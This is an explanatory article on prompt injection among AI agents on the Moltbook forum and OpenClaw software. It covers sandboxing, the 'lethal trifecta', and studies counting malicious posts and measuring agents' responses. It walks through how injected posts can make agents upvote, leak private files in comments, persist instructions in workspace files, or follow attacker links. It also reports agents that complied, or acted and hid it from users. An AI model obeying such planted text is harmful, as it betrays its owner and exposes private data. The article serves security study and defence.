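# Prompt injection between AI agents on shared platforms, and how sandboxing limits the harm

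## How a post can become an action

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model is given only as material to read, and the model follows it as an instruction. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text comes from a web page, email, file or forum post rather than from the user. In a chatbot, the attack usually produces a wrong or strange answer. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, change files or run commands, so an attack on an agent can cause an action that its owner never asked for.

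Since January 2026, agents have had their own public forum, Moltbook, where they read posts by authors their owners do not know. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, a program that can give a model access to its owner's files, accounts and command line. Whether a hostile post does harm depends on whether the model follows the text and whether the software around the model allows the resulting action. A sandbox, which is part of that software, limits what an agent's actions can reach, whatever the model has read.

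### One stream of text

A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words in numerical form. Before each reply, the surrounding software assembles this sequence, called the context, from standing instructions, the owner's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or posts the task calls for. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces prompt injection to this step. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source, since all of them arrive in the same sequence.

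Developers label the parts of a model's input. Special tokens mark where the user's turn begins and ends, and chat models are trained to give the owner's words more weight than a retrieved page. OpenClaw puts boundary markers around outside content, with a note that the source is external. It also removes the special tokens of several common model families from that content, because some self-hosted model servers would read such a token in a web page as a real boundary, and the page could then pass off its own words as a new turn. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* describes this filter as closing one specific bypass. The boundary markers are also just tokens in the input, so they make the model more likely to treat a post as a quotation but cannot guarantee it.

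Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advised developers to reduce the impact of attacks.

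Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". A Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month, and Willison independently coined the term that September and popularized it. Most early examples were direct, meaning that the user typed the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, was the first research paper to describe the indirect form, and it reported successful attacks on several systems, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's Codex. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, while prompt injection makes the model act against its own user. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

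Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenClaw's developers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates exclude cases where the agent obeyed openly. OpenClaw's developers add that published attacks have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time once a human attacker adapts to them.

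An attacker who posts on a forum needs only some of the agents that read the post to obey it, so even a low success rate can be enough. If 10,000 agents read one post and each had a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about 50 would obey. The real number could be far from that, since readers run different models and an attacker can choose the wording that worked best.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and has had its present name since 30 January 2026. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's, and talks to it through a messaging service such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. A process called the Gateway runs on that computer and passes messages and actions back and forth. Steinberger announced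 in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August.

The model acts through tools. OpenClaw's *Overview* lists tools for running commands, reading and editing files, fetching web pages, operating a browser, sending messages and scheduling later work. Each tool is a function with a name and defined inputs, and OpenClaw sends the model a description of every tool the agent may use. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names the function and fills in its inputs. OpenClaw, not the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context, where the model can act on it.

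OpenClaw agents differ from one another largely because of a folder of text files called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one file holds operating instructions, another the agent's persona and limits, and a third the owner's preferences, and OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session. The folder also contains a daily log and a file of long-term memories. The agent can write to this folder, which helps it remember things but also means an injected instruction can be saved there. If a post can get an agent to copy a line into a file that OpenClaw loads each time, the line will come back in later sessions even after the post is gone, which security researchers call persistence.

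Skills extend what an agent knows how to do. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, sometimes with code, which OpenClaw adds to the agent's prompt. Owners can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Some third-party skills that owners installed in 2026 were malicious.

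The last component is the heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up. Most chat software starts a model turn only when a person writes, but OpenClaw also started one at a fixed interval so the agent could check for anything that needed attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. In early 2026 the owner kept the list of things to check in a workspace file. The developers have since moved the heartbeat into OpenClaw's general scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation now gets one ordinary job, named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval.

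Moltbook is a site that agents can visit as part of their heartbeat. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. It resembles Reddit, with threaded discussions in topic groups called "submolts", but its rules let only agents post, comment and vote, while people can only read. An agent joins by using a skill. Willison read that skill in the site's first days and found that it gave the agent commands for registering, reading and posting. It also added an entry to the heartbeat checklist telling the agent to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook's site and follow them if four hours had passed since its last visit. He pointed out that whoever controlled the site, whether its owner or an intruder, could therefore direct every agent that had joined this way. On a visit, an agent thus reads both instructions that its owner has agreed to let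 it follow and posts that nobody has vouched for.

The site listed 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June 2026, but only 206,839 of them had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and two co-authors, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and counted about 185,000 active agents. That count is close to the verified figure and suggests that registrations overstate the real readership more than tenfold. The paper also found that activity and popularity are very uneven, much as in human communities. A few posts get a large share of the attention, so a hostile post that became popular would reach far more agents than an average one.

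People disagree about how much of this activity runs without human involvement. CNBC reported in February 2026 that posting and commenting appeared to follow explicit human direction each time. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, posted on Moltbook himself by copying the commands meant for agents. The site then added a puzzle that is easy for a language model and slow for a person, but a person can still pass by giving the puzzle to a model. Whether a person or a program wrote a post makes little difference to the agent reading it, because both kinds of post arrive as the same kind of text.

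### One post, step by step

Suppose that a post on Moltbook ends by asking its readers to upvote it. This is how the request can turn into a vote:

1. An agent, or a person using an agent's account, publishes the post.
2. On another owner's computer the heartbeat comes due. OpenClaw starts a turn of the model although the owner has sent nothing. The context holds the workspace files, the descriptions of the tools and a scheduled prompt.
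3. The checklist includes a visit to Moltbook, so the model outputs a tool call that asks for recent posts. OpenClaw runs the call, and Moltbook's server sends back the posts.
4. OpenClaw adds them to the context. The owner's instructions and the stranger's request now stand in one sequence.
5. The model produces its next output. This may be a summary that ignores the request, or it may be a second tool call, one that casts an upvote. So far the post has changed nothing outside the context.
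6. OpenClaw runs that call with the agent's own Moltbook key. The server records the vote, and the count under the post goes up by one.

Each program did what its developers built it to do, and nobody broke into anything. The owner may not mind the vote, having sent the agent to the forum to take part. It can be hard to decide whether such a vote is an injection, because the server record is the same whether the agent judged the post worth a vote or obeyed an instruction in it.

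A post could instead contain a request to reply with the contents of a private file. The first four steps would be the same. At the fifth, the model may output a call to read the file, and OpenClaw opens it if the agent has permission. The contents then enter the context, and one more call can post them in a public comment. A well-trained model is more likely to refuse this request than the first one, but the attack can work only if the agent has the necessary permissions. An agent that can only vote can't read the file or post a comment, whatever text the model outputs.

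Many OpenClaw agents already have the wider permissions. The commands that Moltbook's skill supplied run on the command line, and an agent with unrestricted command-line access can also use it to read files. The workspace folder does not confine the agent either. OpenClaw's developers warn that it is only the default location for the agent's work and "not a hard sandbox", because a tool given a full path can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the owner has turned sandboxing on. OpenClaw keeps its own credentials in a folder on the same disk.

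### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls a dangerous combination of three permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of the model can get the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular kind of theft.

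Users can easily combine all three parts by accident. An email tool supplies two of them, since the mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. Almost anything that contacts the internet supplies the third. Willison counts requests to web services, loaded images, and even links that the user might click, because the address of an image or link can carry the stolen text. In one case from 2025, a single connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had all three. It could read public issues filed by strangers, open the owner's private code, and publish proposed changes that could include that code.

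He also lists more than a dozen commercial products in which he had seen such attacks reported between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. In almost every case the vendor fixed the fault promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave, though the models still followed instructions in content. The vendors could do this because each controlled a whole product. He warns that people who combine tools from different sources have no vendor who can block that route for them. He is also sceptical of commercial filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

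Membership in Moltbook alone gives an agent two parts of the trifecta, untrusted text to read and a way to send data out by posting. The owner supplies the third part, private data, often because they run OpenClaw to help with things like their calendar and inbox. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes the same arrangement for an agent that researches a topic and writes social media posts about it. Instructions hidden in a search result lead the agent to read secrets and publish them. The scenario is hypothetical and the company sells security products, but each step is an ordinary use of the software.

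Some agents have no access to private data. If an owner runs one on a rented machine with nothing personal on it, the main thing left to steal is the agent's own keys. The trifecta also covers only theft. An agent can delete files without being able to send data out, and the solicited upvote required no private data. Removing one part of the trifecta protects an owner's secrets, but preventing other harms requires different limits.

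### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by software outside the model, that limits what an agent's actions can reach. It can restrict which files the agent's programs may read or change, which network addresses they may contact, and which credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on an account) they can access. It can also restrict which programs may run and which running programs they may interfere with. A sandbox may impose only some of these limits. For example, it may restrict access to files but leave the network open, which is a large gap.

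The lightest kind of sandbox uses restrictions that the operating system places on an ordinary program. The program runs on the owner's computer, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks access to anything the program hasn't been allowed to use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this on Linux with a tool called bubblewrap. A container gofurther and gives the program its own file system, its own list of running processes and, if the owner wishes, its own network. It still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. An attacker inside one has to get past the software that simulates the hardware, which is generally harder, but a virtual machine uses more memory and takes longer to start.

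OpenClaw's sandbox, which is off unless the owner turns it on, normally uses containers. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the agent's file and command tools run by default inside a container that has a separate workspace and no network access. Commands there do not inherit the host's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. An owner can give the agent access to extra folders by mounting them into the container, though OpenClaw refuses several folders where common programs store credentials. The Gateway runs outside the container, as does any tool that the owner has explicitly allowed to run there. The developers do not call the sandbox a perfect boundary.

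Turning on sandboxing is not always enough. One setting sandboxes every session except the main one, which suits an owner who trusts private chats but not group chats. However, heartbeat turns run in the main session by default, so with this setting an agent's unattended visits to Moltbook would run directly on the owner's computer.

The ban on network access also blocks the commands an agent uses to take part in the forum. An owner who wants the agent there has to allow some access, but can restrict it with an egress control, a rule on where data may go. The strictest version that still lets the agent take part is an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations, containing just Moltbook. Even then, the agent can leak a secret in a Moltbook comment. Limits on files and credentials therefore have to provide much of the protection that a closed network would provide elsewhere.

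A stronger sandbox does not protect the accounts an agent can already use from inside it. In Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agents run on virtual machines in a commercial cloud, which keeps them away from the researchers' own computers. If an owner gives such an agent the password to a mailbox, an injected instruction can still make the agent use the mailbox without escaping the virtual machine.

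### Enforced rules and written requests

Owners can also tell an agent what not to do. By default, OpenClaw instructs the agent not to dump directories or secrets into chat, and not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asks. These instructions go into the same context as the stranger's post, and both influence the model's output. The model usually follows the owner's instructions, but a cleverly worded post can override them. They can also fail by chance, because the same model given the same context does not always produce the same output.

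An enforced rule holds even if a post persuades the model to try to break it. When an owner removes a tool, OpenClaw applies the change before it contacts the model, so the model does not receive the tool's description. When a sandbox blocks an address, the connection fails. A written instruction can look like an enforced rule. An owner might write in the tools section of the agent's instruction file that the agent cannot use the command line, but OpenClaw's developers point out that this section is only guidance and does not control which tools are available.

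A sandbox limits harm only while it is running, and products differ in what they do when it is unavailable. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox, though the owner can set it to stop instead. OpenClaw refuses to run a command that the owner has explicitly assigned to a sandbox if none is available.

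Enforced rules also cannot take into account why an agent is using a file, address or function. A rule can permit or forbid all comments on Moltbook, but it cannot easily permit friendly comments while blocking one that reveals where the owner will be on Friday. The model has to make that judgement, guided by its written instructions. The solicited upvote passes every check described here because the agent has permission to vote, the address is on the list, and the key is its own.

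## Counts of malicious instructions on Moltbook

Within three days of Moltbook's launch, the site had some posts requesting upvotes from agents and others meant to get them to run commands. Several research groups have counted such posts, and their headline figures range from 0.35% to more than 18% of posts. The groups studied different weeks and used different methods, but the largest differences come from what each counted as an attack. They all counted text on the site and could not see how many agents followed the instructions.

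### Three early counts

Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, published the first count on 31 January 2026 in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first days. The sample included nearly half of all posts at the time but only about 1% of comments. They flagged 506 posts, or 2.6%, as containing instructions aimed at AI readers. One account wrote 60 of these, 59 of them duplicates, and used hidden text to ask agents for upvotes and follows.

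Riegler and Gautam also attribute 61% of "API injection" (commands for the site's programming interface, placed where an agent might run them) and 86% of manipulative content to one malicious actor. These percentages come from very small counts, 17 of 28 comments and 18 of 21 pattern matches. The actor's account had written only 4 posts and 24 comments.

For *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched a later copy of the Simula archive, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents. They looked for seven types of text patterns and found 15,915 attack matches. API injection made up 61.5% of the matches, social engineering 31.9% and prompt injection 3.7%. Social engineering here means trying to talk an agent into something, for example by urging it to free itself from human rules.

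For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, translated those not in English, and used a language model instead of patterns to find harmful posts. The model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful: 12.88% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic, 1.48% as malicious, and a small remainder without a label. The malicious label, given to 3,378 posts, was for explicit exploitation. Some of these posts urged agents to install untrusted skills, run commands on the owner's computer or reveal keys. Others offered free access to a model through a stranger's server, which would let the stranger read every prompt and alter the replies.

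| | Riegler and Gautam | Zhang and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | 28–31 January | 28 January–5 February | 28 January–13 February |
| Sample | 19,802 posts, 2,812 comments | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | 228,684 posts |
| Method | Text patterns | Text patterns of seven types | Language model, with some checks by people |
| Definition | Posts with instructions aimed at AI readers | Attacks, including persuasion and anti-human rhetoric | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts |
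| Result | 506 posts (2.6%) | 15,915 matches, 3.7% of them prompt injection | 18.28% harmful, 1.48% malicious |

### Why the figures differ

The percentages are shares of different totals. Riegler and Gautam's 2.6% and 10a Labs' 18.28% are shares of all posts, while Zhang and colleagues' 3.7% for prompt injection is a share of attack matches. That 3.7% is about 590 matches, or 0.12% of the posts and comments they searched.

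Their label is also unusually narrow, because a command planted in a post for agents to run would ordinarily count as prompt injection too. API injection and prompt injection together account for about 10,400 matches, or 2.1% of posts and comments, which is close to Riegler and Gautam's 2.6%. The comparison is rough, since one item can match several patterns and the 2.6% covers only posts. A separate scan in the same paper looked for "agent manipulation", including requests to ignore earlier instructions, and found 5,105 attempts, almost nine times the number labelled prompt injection.

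Patterns match wording regardless of the author's purpose, so a warning that quotes an attack can match as easily as the attack itself. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", which describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code for exploiting it. An agent could run that code, but the post is at least partly a bug report. Patterns also miss attacks that use unlisted wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-count or under-count.

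A language model can recognise an attack in unfamiliar wording, but its results depend on how broadly its instructions define harm. 10a Labs' manipulative class includes fear appeals, excessive flattery and anti-human rhetoric, much of which doesn't call for any specific action. This class makes up about 70% of the harmful posts. Staff checked roughly 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that the class may be too broad. In principle, an attack could also influence the model, because the model has to read the post.

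The malicious class is a better guide to technical attacks, and a security specialist reviewed its posts. However, it also includes many posts that are not prompt injection. Its largest groups of similar posts were a trading-signal scam, predictions of the collapse of civilisation, and links to cryptocurrency scams.

The count may also miss many injections. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by the same operator, published 1,884 posts containing a hidden request for upvotes and follows. If the model had labelled them all malicious, they would make up more than half of the malicious class, but the largest group of similar posts in that class makes up only about 6% of it. Either the model put most of these near-identical posts in another class, or the researchers removed duplicates before grouping the posts.

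Duplicates can also cause an undercount when they are posted faster than a collector fetches them. The same two accounts published another 5,295 posts with a slogan about trading votes, including 4,999 in a single minute. Riegler and Gautam's sample contains only 60 posts with hidden instructions from one of these accounts. Their collector normally fetches 50 posts every two minutes, so it would miss most of a burst like that. Counts also depend on when the posts were made. The share of content matching Zhang and colleagues' attack patterns reached 20% on the second day and then settled at about 4%.

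Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. They counted any post with at least one word such as "use", "run" or "should", so their figure includes a great deal of ordinary advice. It therefore doesn't support the 18.28% figure, although the two numbers are close.

### Counts after February

The Simula group later extended its count to 14 April. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) searched 2,615,098 posts with 11 text patterns and flagged 9,247 (0.35%), written by 1,746 agents. They have not tested how many of the flagged posts are real attacks or how many attacks the patterns missed.

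The flagged share fell from 2.6% to 0.35% mostly because the number of other posts grew. The January sample had about 170 flagged posts a day and the longer one about 120, while the number of posts collected each day grew fivefold. Two groups devoted to minting a cryptocurrency token produced 19% of all posts in the longer sample. The two counts may have used different patterns, so the fall in flagged posts per day is uncertain. On the busiest day, 9 February, the collector caught fewer than a tenth of the posts.

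*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), by a master's student, reports a much higher figure, with keyword matches in 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments. In a smaller first sample, 65% of the matches were phrases used to make a model adopt another persona, which also occur in role-play, and another 17% were marketing. Keane gives the rate in that first sample as 18.85%, but the paper's table shows 4,209 matches among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%.

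The same keywords matched 0.5% of the sample from Clawk, another agent platform, and 2.51% of the sample from 4claw, a third. Keane attributes the gap to the platforms' design. A few busy accounts could also explain it, since the Clawk and 4claw samples were small and one account supplied 27% of the matches in the first Moltbook sample.

Studies of ordinary web pages give a better idea of how many matches are false. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases. They then reviewed the matches, taking similar ones in groups, to separate real instructions from tutorials, documentation and news articles. Across all their sources, 15,387 of 31,206 matches were real instructions. Most of the matches came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where 12,075 of 27,860 (43%) were real.

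Google met the same problem when it scanned Common Crawl. Many of the early matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove them, according to SecurityWeek. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the people writing the injections seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Google left social media for a separate study.

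Nobody has published a similar check of the matches on Moltbook. False matches could be even more common there, because agents often discuss security. Zhang and colleagues found, using a broad keyword measure, that 13.6% of posts touched on security and attacks. If half of the 9,247 posts in the April count were false matches, the rate would fall below 0.2%, not counting any attacks the patterns missed.

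People or agents with accounts plant the instructions on Moltbook, whereas site operators placed 81% of those in Common Crawl and only 1.8% came from comments and other user interactions. Many of the web instructions are defensive, such as those telling AI crawlers not to use a page's content. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of cases to 54 templates, so there are far fewer distinct attacks than instances.

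### Votes as evidence of success

Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection. Social engineering was more common among their matches, at 31.9% against 3.7%, but those figures measure how often people or agents tried each method, not how well it worked. The evidence for success is that attack posts scored an average of 309.3, against 51.3 for normal posts, and received about twice as many comments. The four top-scoring posts were all social engineering.

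Those top scores cannot be a count of persuaded agents. The highest was 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Moltbook's roughly 1.5 million registered accounts could in principle have cast that many separate votes, but no more than 10,037 agents were active in any 24-hour period. A simpler explanation is the flaw described in "The Scoreboard is Fake", which involved how votes sent at the same moment were counted.

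The scores also later fell. Riegler and Gautam recorded 65,306 points for an anti-human manifesto in January, while Zhang and colleagues give 190 for a post with the same title and author. By April, the highest score in the Simula archive was 8,014. The archive keeps the latest score its collector retrieved, so the drop may mean that Moltbook removed false votes. Gautam and colleagues do not explain it.

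A few inflated scores can distort an average. In a set of 10,000 posts, for example, the top four scores would add about 277 points to the mean, more than the gap between attack posts and normal ones.

Comments are not much better as evidence. Three of the site's four most active accounts wrote three of the four top posts, and those three accounts also wrote more than 65,000 comments. Just over half of all comments were exact duplicates, and most posts that received a reply got the first one within a minute. "The Scoreboard is Fake", which the paper classes as prompt injection, drew 9,941 comments, nearly three times as many as any of the four social engineering posts.

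Social engineering may still work better than direct commands. Text that tries to persuade an agent could get past a filter that looks for commands, and it might be harder for a model to recognise as an attack. Testing this would require sending both kinds of post to comparable agents and recording what they did.

### How much people steered the posters

People directing agents were probably behind many of the early posts that drew public attention. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler said the two most manipulative accounts in his report "were instructed to have this behaviour". About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered accounts. This ownership figure also weakens his report's suggestion that the silent majority of accounts might be a "dormant botnet", because a registered account need not have a running agent behind it.

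Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment, which can make the intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced.

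Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for this test. The test classified 15.3% of those agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and an agent religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, and their activity collapsed after Moltbook intervened.

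Li used an outage to check the method. After a security breach at the end of January, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were attending to the agents with irregular timing.

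The outage could also have produced part of this result. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour gap and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced if the calculation included the gap. Only agents that returned after the outage would have such a gap in their record.

Li found no significant association between the timing classes and either promotional language or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li reads this as a sign that the three signals capture different kinds of human influence, but it also means neither of the other two confirms the timing measure. Evidence from the time of day is mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw activity peak during American and European working hours in the first nine days, which suggests human direction. Gautam and colleagues found posts spread almost evenly around the clock over 78 days and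 took this as a sign of automation.

Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is strong enough that readers cannot assume a Moltbook post shows what an agent would write unprompted. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) similarly warns that some accounts may share one controller and that some content may come from people imitating agents.

10a Labs replies that its findings do not depend on who was posting, because an injected instruction is dangerous whoever wrote it. This is right about the security of readers, but the origin of a post matters more for prevention. If a few operators produce most of the hostile text, a site can remove much of it by blocking them.

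If Li is right that people prompt most active agents directly, some owners may be watching when their agent reads a hostile post, and could stop it. An agent on an unattended heartbeat has no one watching who could intervene. Posting records are little help in estimating how common these agents are, because an agent can read the forum every few hours without ever posting.

### Replies and obedience

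Counts of attack posts don't measure how many agents were compromised. A post counts as an attempt even if no agent reads it or acts on it, and a single post could in principle mislead thousands of agents. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromise, and Manik and Wang had no record of whether any agent carried out an instruction. Riegler and Gautam describe manipulation between agents as effective, but their evidence consists of posts, comments and votes.

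Replies show only part of how readers reacted. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to attack posts as defensive (warnings or reports), 4.9% as compliant, and 17.0% as engaging with the post as a philosophical question. They argue that training models to be thoughtful makes them treat attacks as interesting discussion instead of as threats.

The data don't support a claim that strong. An agent can debate a manifesto about freedom without breaking any rule, so a philosophical reply is not a partial success for the attacker. Some of these replies may not be responses to the post. The most duplicated comment on the site was a "contemplation" text that appeared 10,637 times, and a keyword classifier could easily label it as philosophical engagement by mistake.

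The 4.9% does not measure how often agents obeyed, either. An agent can write that it agrees and then do nothing, and the figure would not include an agent that cast the requested vote or sent a file elsewhere without replying.

Manik and Wang found that posts with action-inducing language drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts, which they interpret as agents regulating one another. However, their classifier relied on words such as "unsafe" and "risky", and a warning in the comments protects another agent only if that agent reads it before acting.

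Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models obey injected instructions in 5,200 controlled trials, in which 13 models processed web pages containing real injections. Smaller models given plain text complied in up to 8% of trials, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The task was to summarise a page, so these rates do not carry over to agents that can vote, run commands or remember what they read. On Moltbook itself, more than 1,000 agent endpoints followed a test link, which is more direct evidence that agents act on posts.

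## A test link that more than 1,000 agent endpoints followed

In February 2026 the security researchers Stav Cohen and Joao Donato published posts on Moltbook that linked to a harmless page on a website they controlled, which logged its visitors. In under a week the page received more than 1,600 requests from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Unlike the counts of posts and replies, these requests are evidence that agents acted outside the forum after reading a stranger's text.

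Cohen and Donato work for the research arm of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents and so has a reason to make Moltbook sound dangerous. The page describing the test also promotes the company's products. The report's title overstates the data, because a botnet is a group of computers that carry out an attacker's commands, whereas these agents opened a web page, fewer than two times each on average. However, the researchers also concluded that Moltbook was much smaller and less autonomous than its publicity suggested, which does little to help Zenity's sales. Press articles such as The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* repeat the company's figures, so they aren't independent confirmation.

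### How the test worked

The researchers wanted to find out how many agents were really active, where they ran, and whether posts could direct them. To measure this influence without causing damage, they tried to get agents to visit a harmless page. They posted mostly in "general", Moltbook's busiest submolt, and sometimes in smaller ones. Agents found the posts during a heartbeat or while browsing. The page's website logged the internet address behind each request, and the researchers used these addresses to place the visitors on a public world map.

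The United States had 468 addresses, followed by Germany with 72, the United Kingdom with 33, the Netherlands with 31 and Canada with 28. The 14 countries that Zenity Labs lists account for 828 addresses, so the more than 50 other countries had only a few each. The map shows where the agents connected from, which may not be where their owners live. An agent on a rented server, for example, appears in the country of the data centre.

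The researchers also ran their own agents in a laboratory, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They recorded whether each agent ignored a post, voted on it, commented or followed the link. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded much better to posts that resembled ordinary forum discussion.

The studies of Moltbook's posts lacked this kind of comparison. Zhang and colleagues had inferred from votes and comments that social engineering works better than prompt injection, and the laboratory runs, which recorded what agents did, suggest the same. However, Zenity Labs does not report the number of runs or a success rate for any model, so the size of the difference is unknown. The runs also tested only mild actions, and a model that opens a link in a friendly post may still refuse a friendly request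 for a password.

### What a visit shows

For a visit to count, an agent had to fetch the post, read it and make a request to the address it contained. The server log records only the request. The researchers inferred that the agent had fetched and read the post because the visitor had used the link in their posts.

It is less clear that every visit was a prompt injection. An owner who sends an agent to a forum probably expects it to open some links, as a human reader would, and Moltbook's own heartbeat instructions invited agents to browse at their discretion. As with a solicited upvote, the record is the same whether the agent judged the link useful or obeyed the post. The researchers call the whole exercise an influence campaign and wrote the posts to attract visits, but their intention does not show how each model treated the text.

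Even a harmless visit shows the person who runs the website the internet address of the agent's computer or server, and with it an approximate location. The page's text also enters the agent's context, alongside the post. Cohen and Donato did not try this, but an attacker could put a second set of instructions on the page, and Moltbook's moderators would not see them on the forum.

A visit does not show that the agent would have handed over a file or run a program. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* states that the software's standard tool for reading web pages downloads a page and extracts its text but does not run its scripts. A program on the page would therefore start only if the agent made a further tool call.

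Zenity Labs points out that a malicious author could have put far more harmful instructions in the posts. Those instructions would have done harm only if agents obeyed them, and the laboratory agents mostly ignored crude attempts. The company has stronger evidence from its earlier research on OpenClaw, which showed that an indirect prompt injection could lead to lasting control of an agent and then of the computer it ran on. That research did not measure how many of the agents that followed the link were vulnerable to such an attack.

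A smaller experiment on Moltbook that month asked accounts to do more than follow a link, and had less success. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, published by another security company, Tenable, describes how one of its researchers joined the site with a program that posed as an agent. The researcher asked other accounts for simple information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command. This had "minimal success", although some accounts gave information. In reply to friendly interview questions, some also shared their owners' first names or hobbies.

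The researcher saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk, but had no easy way to tell agents from people or spam accounts. Tenable published no counts, so there is no rate to compare with the link test. The two experiments are still consistent with the idea that agents open links and chat about their owners more readily than they run a stranger's commands.

### How many agents followed the link?

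The published totals differ. Zenity Labs reports "over 1,000 unique agents" in its results but says in its conclusion that it observed hundreds. Zenity's product page gives over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests, also in under a week. The company does not explain the difference, but the product page may use an earlier count from the same campaign, since the number of requests per endpoint is almost the same in both sources.

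Each point on their map is an internet address, which may not correspond to exactly one agent. Several agents in one home or office can share an address, which would make the count too low. An agent can also appear under several addresses if its internet provider assigns it a new one during the week, which would make the count too high. If OpenClaw's fetch tool can't extract a page's text, it can retry through an outside service, and the log would then contain that service's address.

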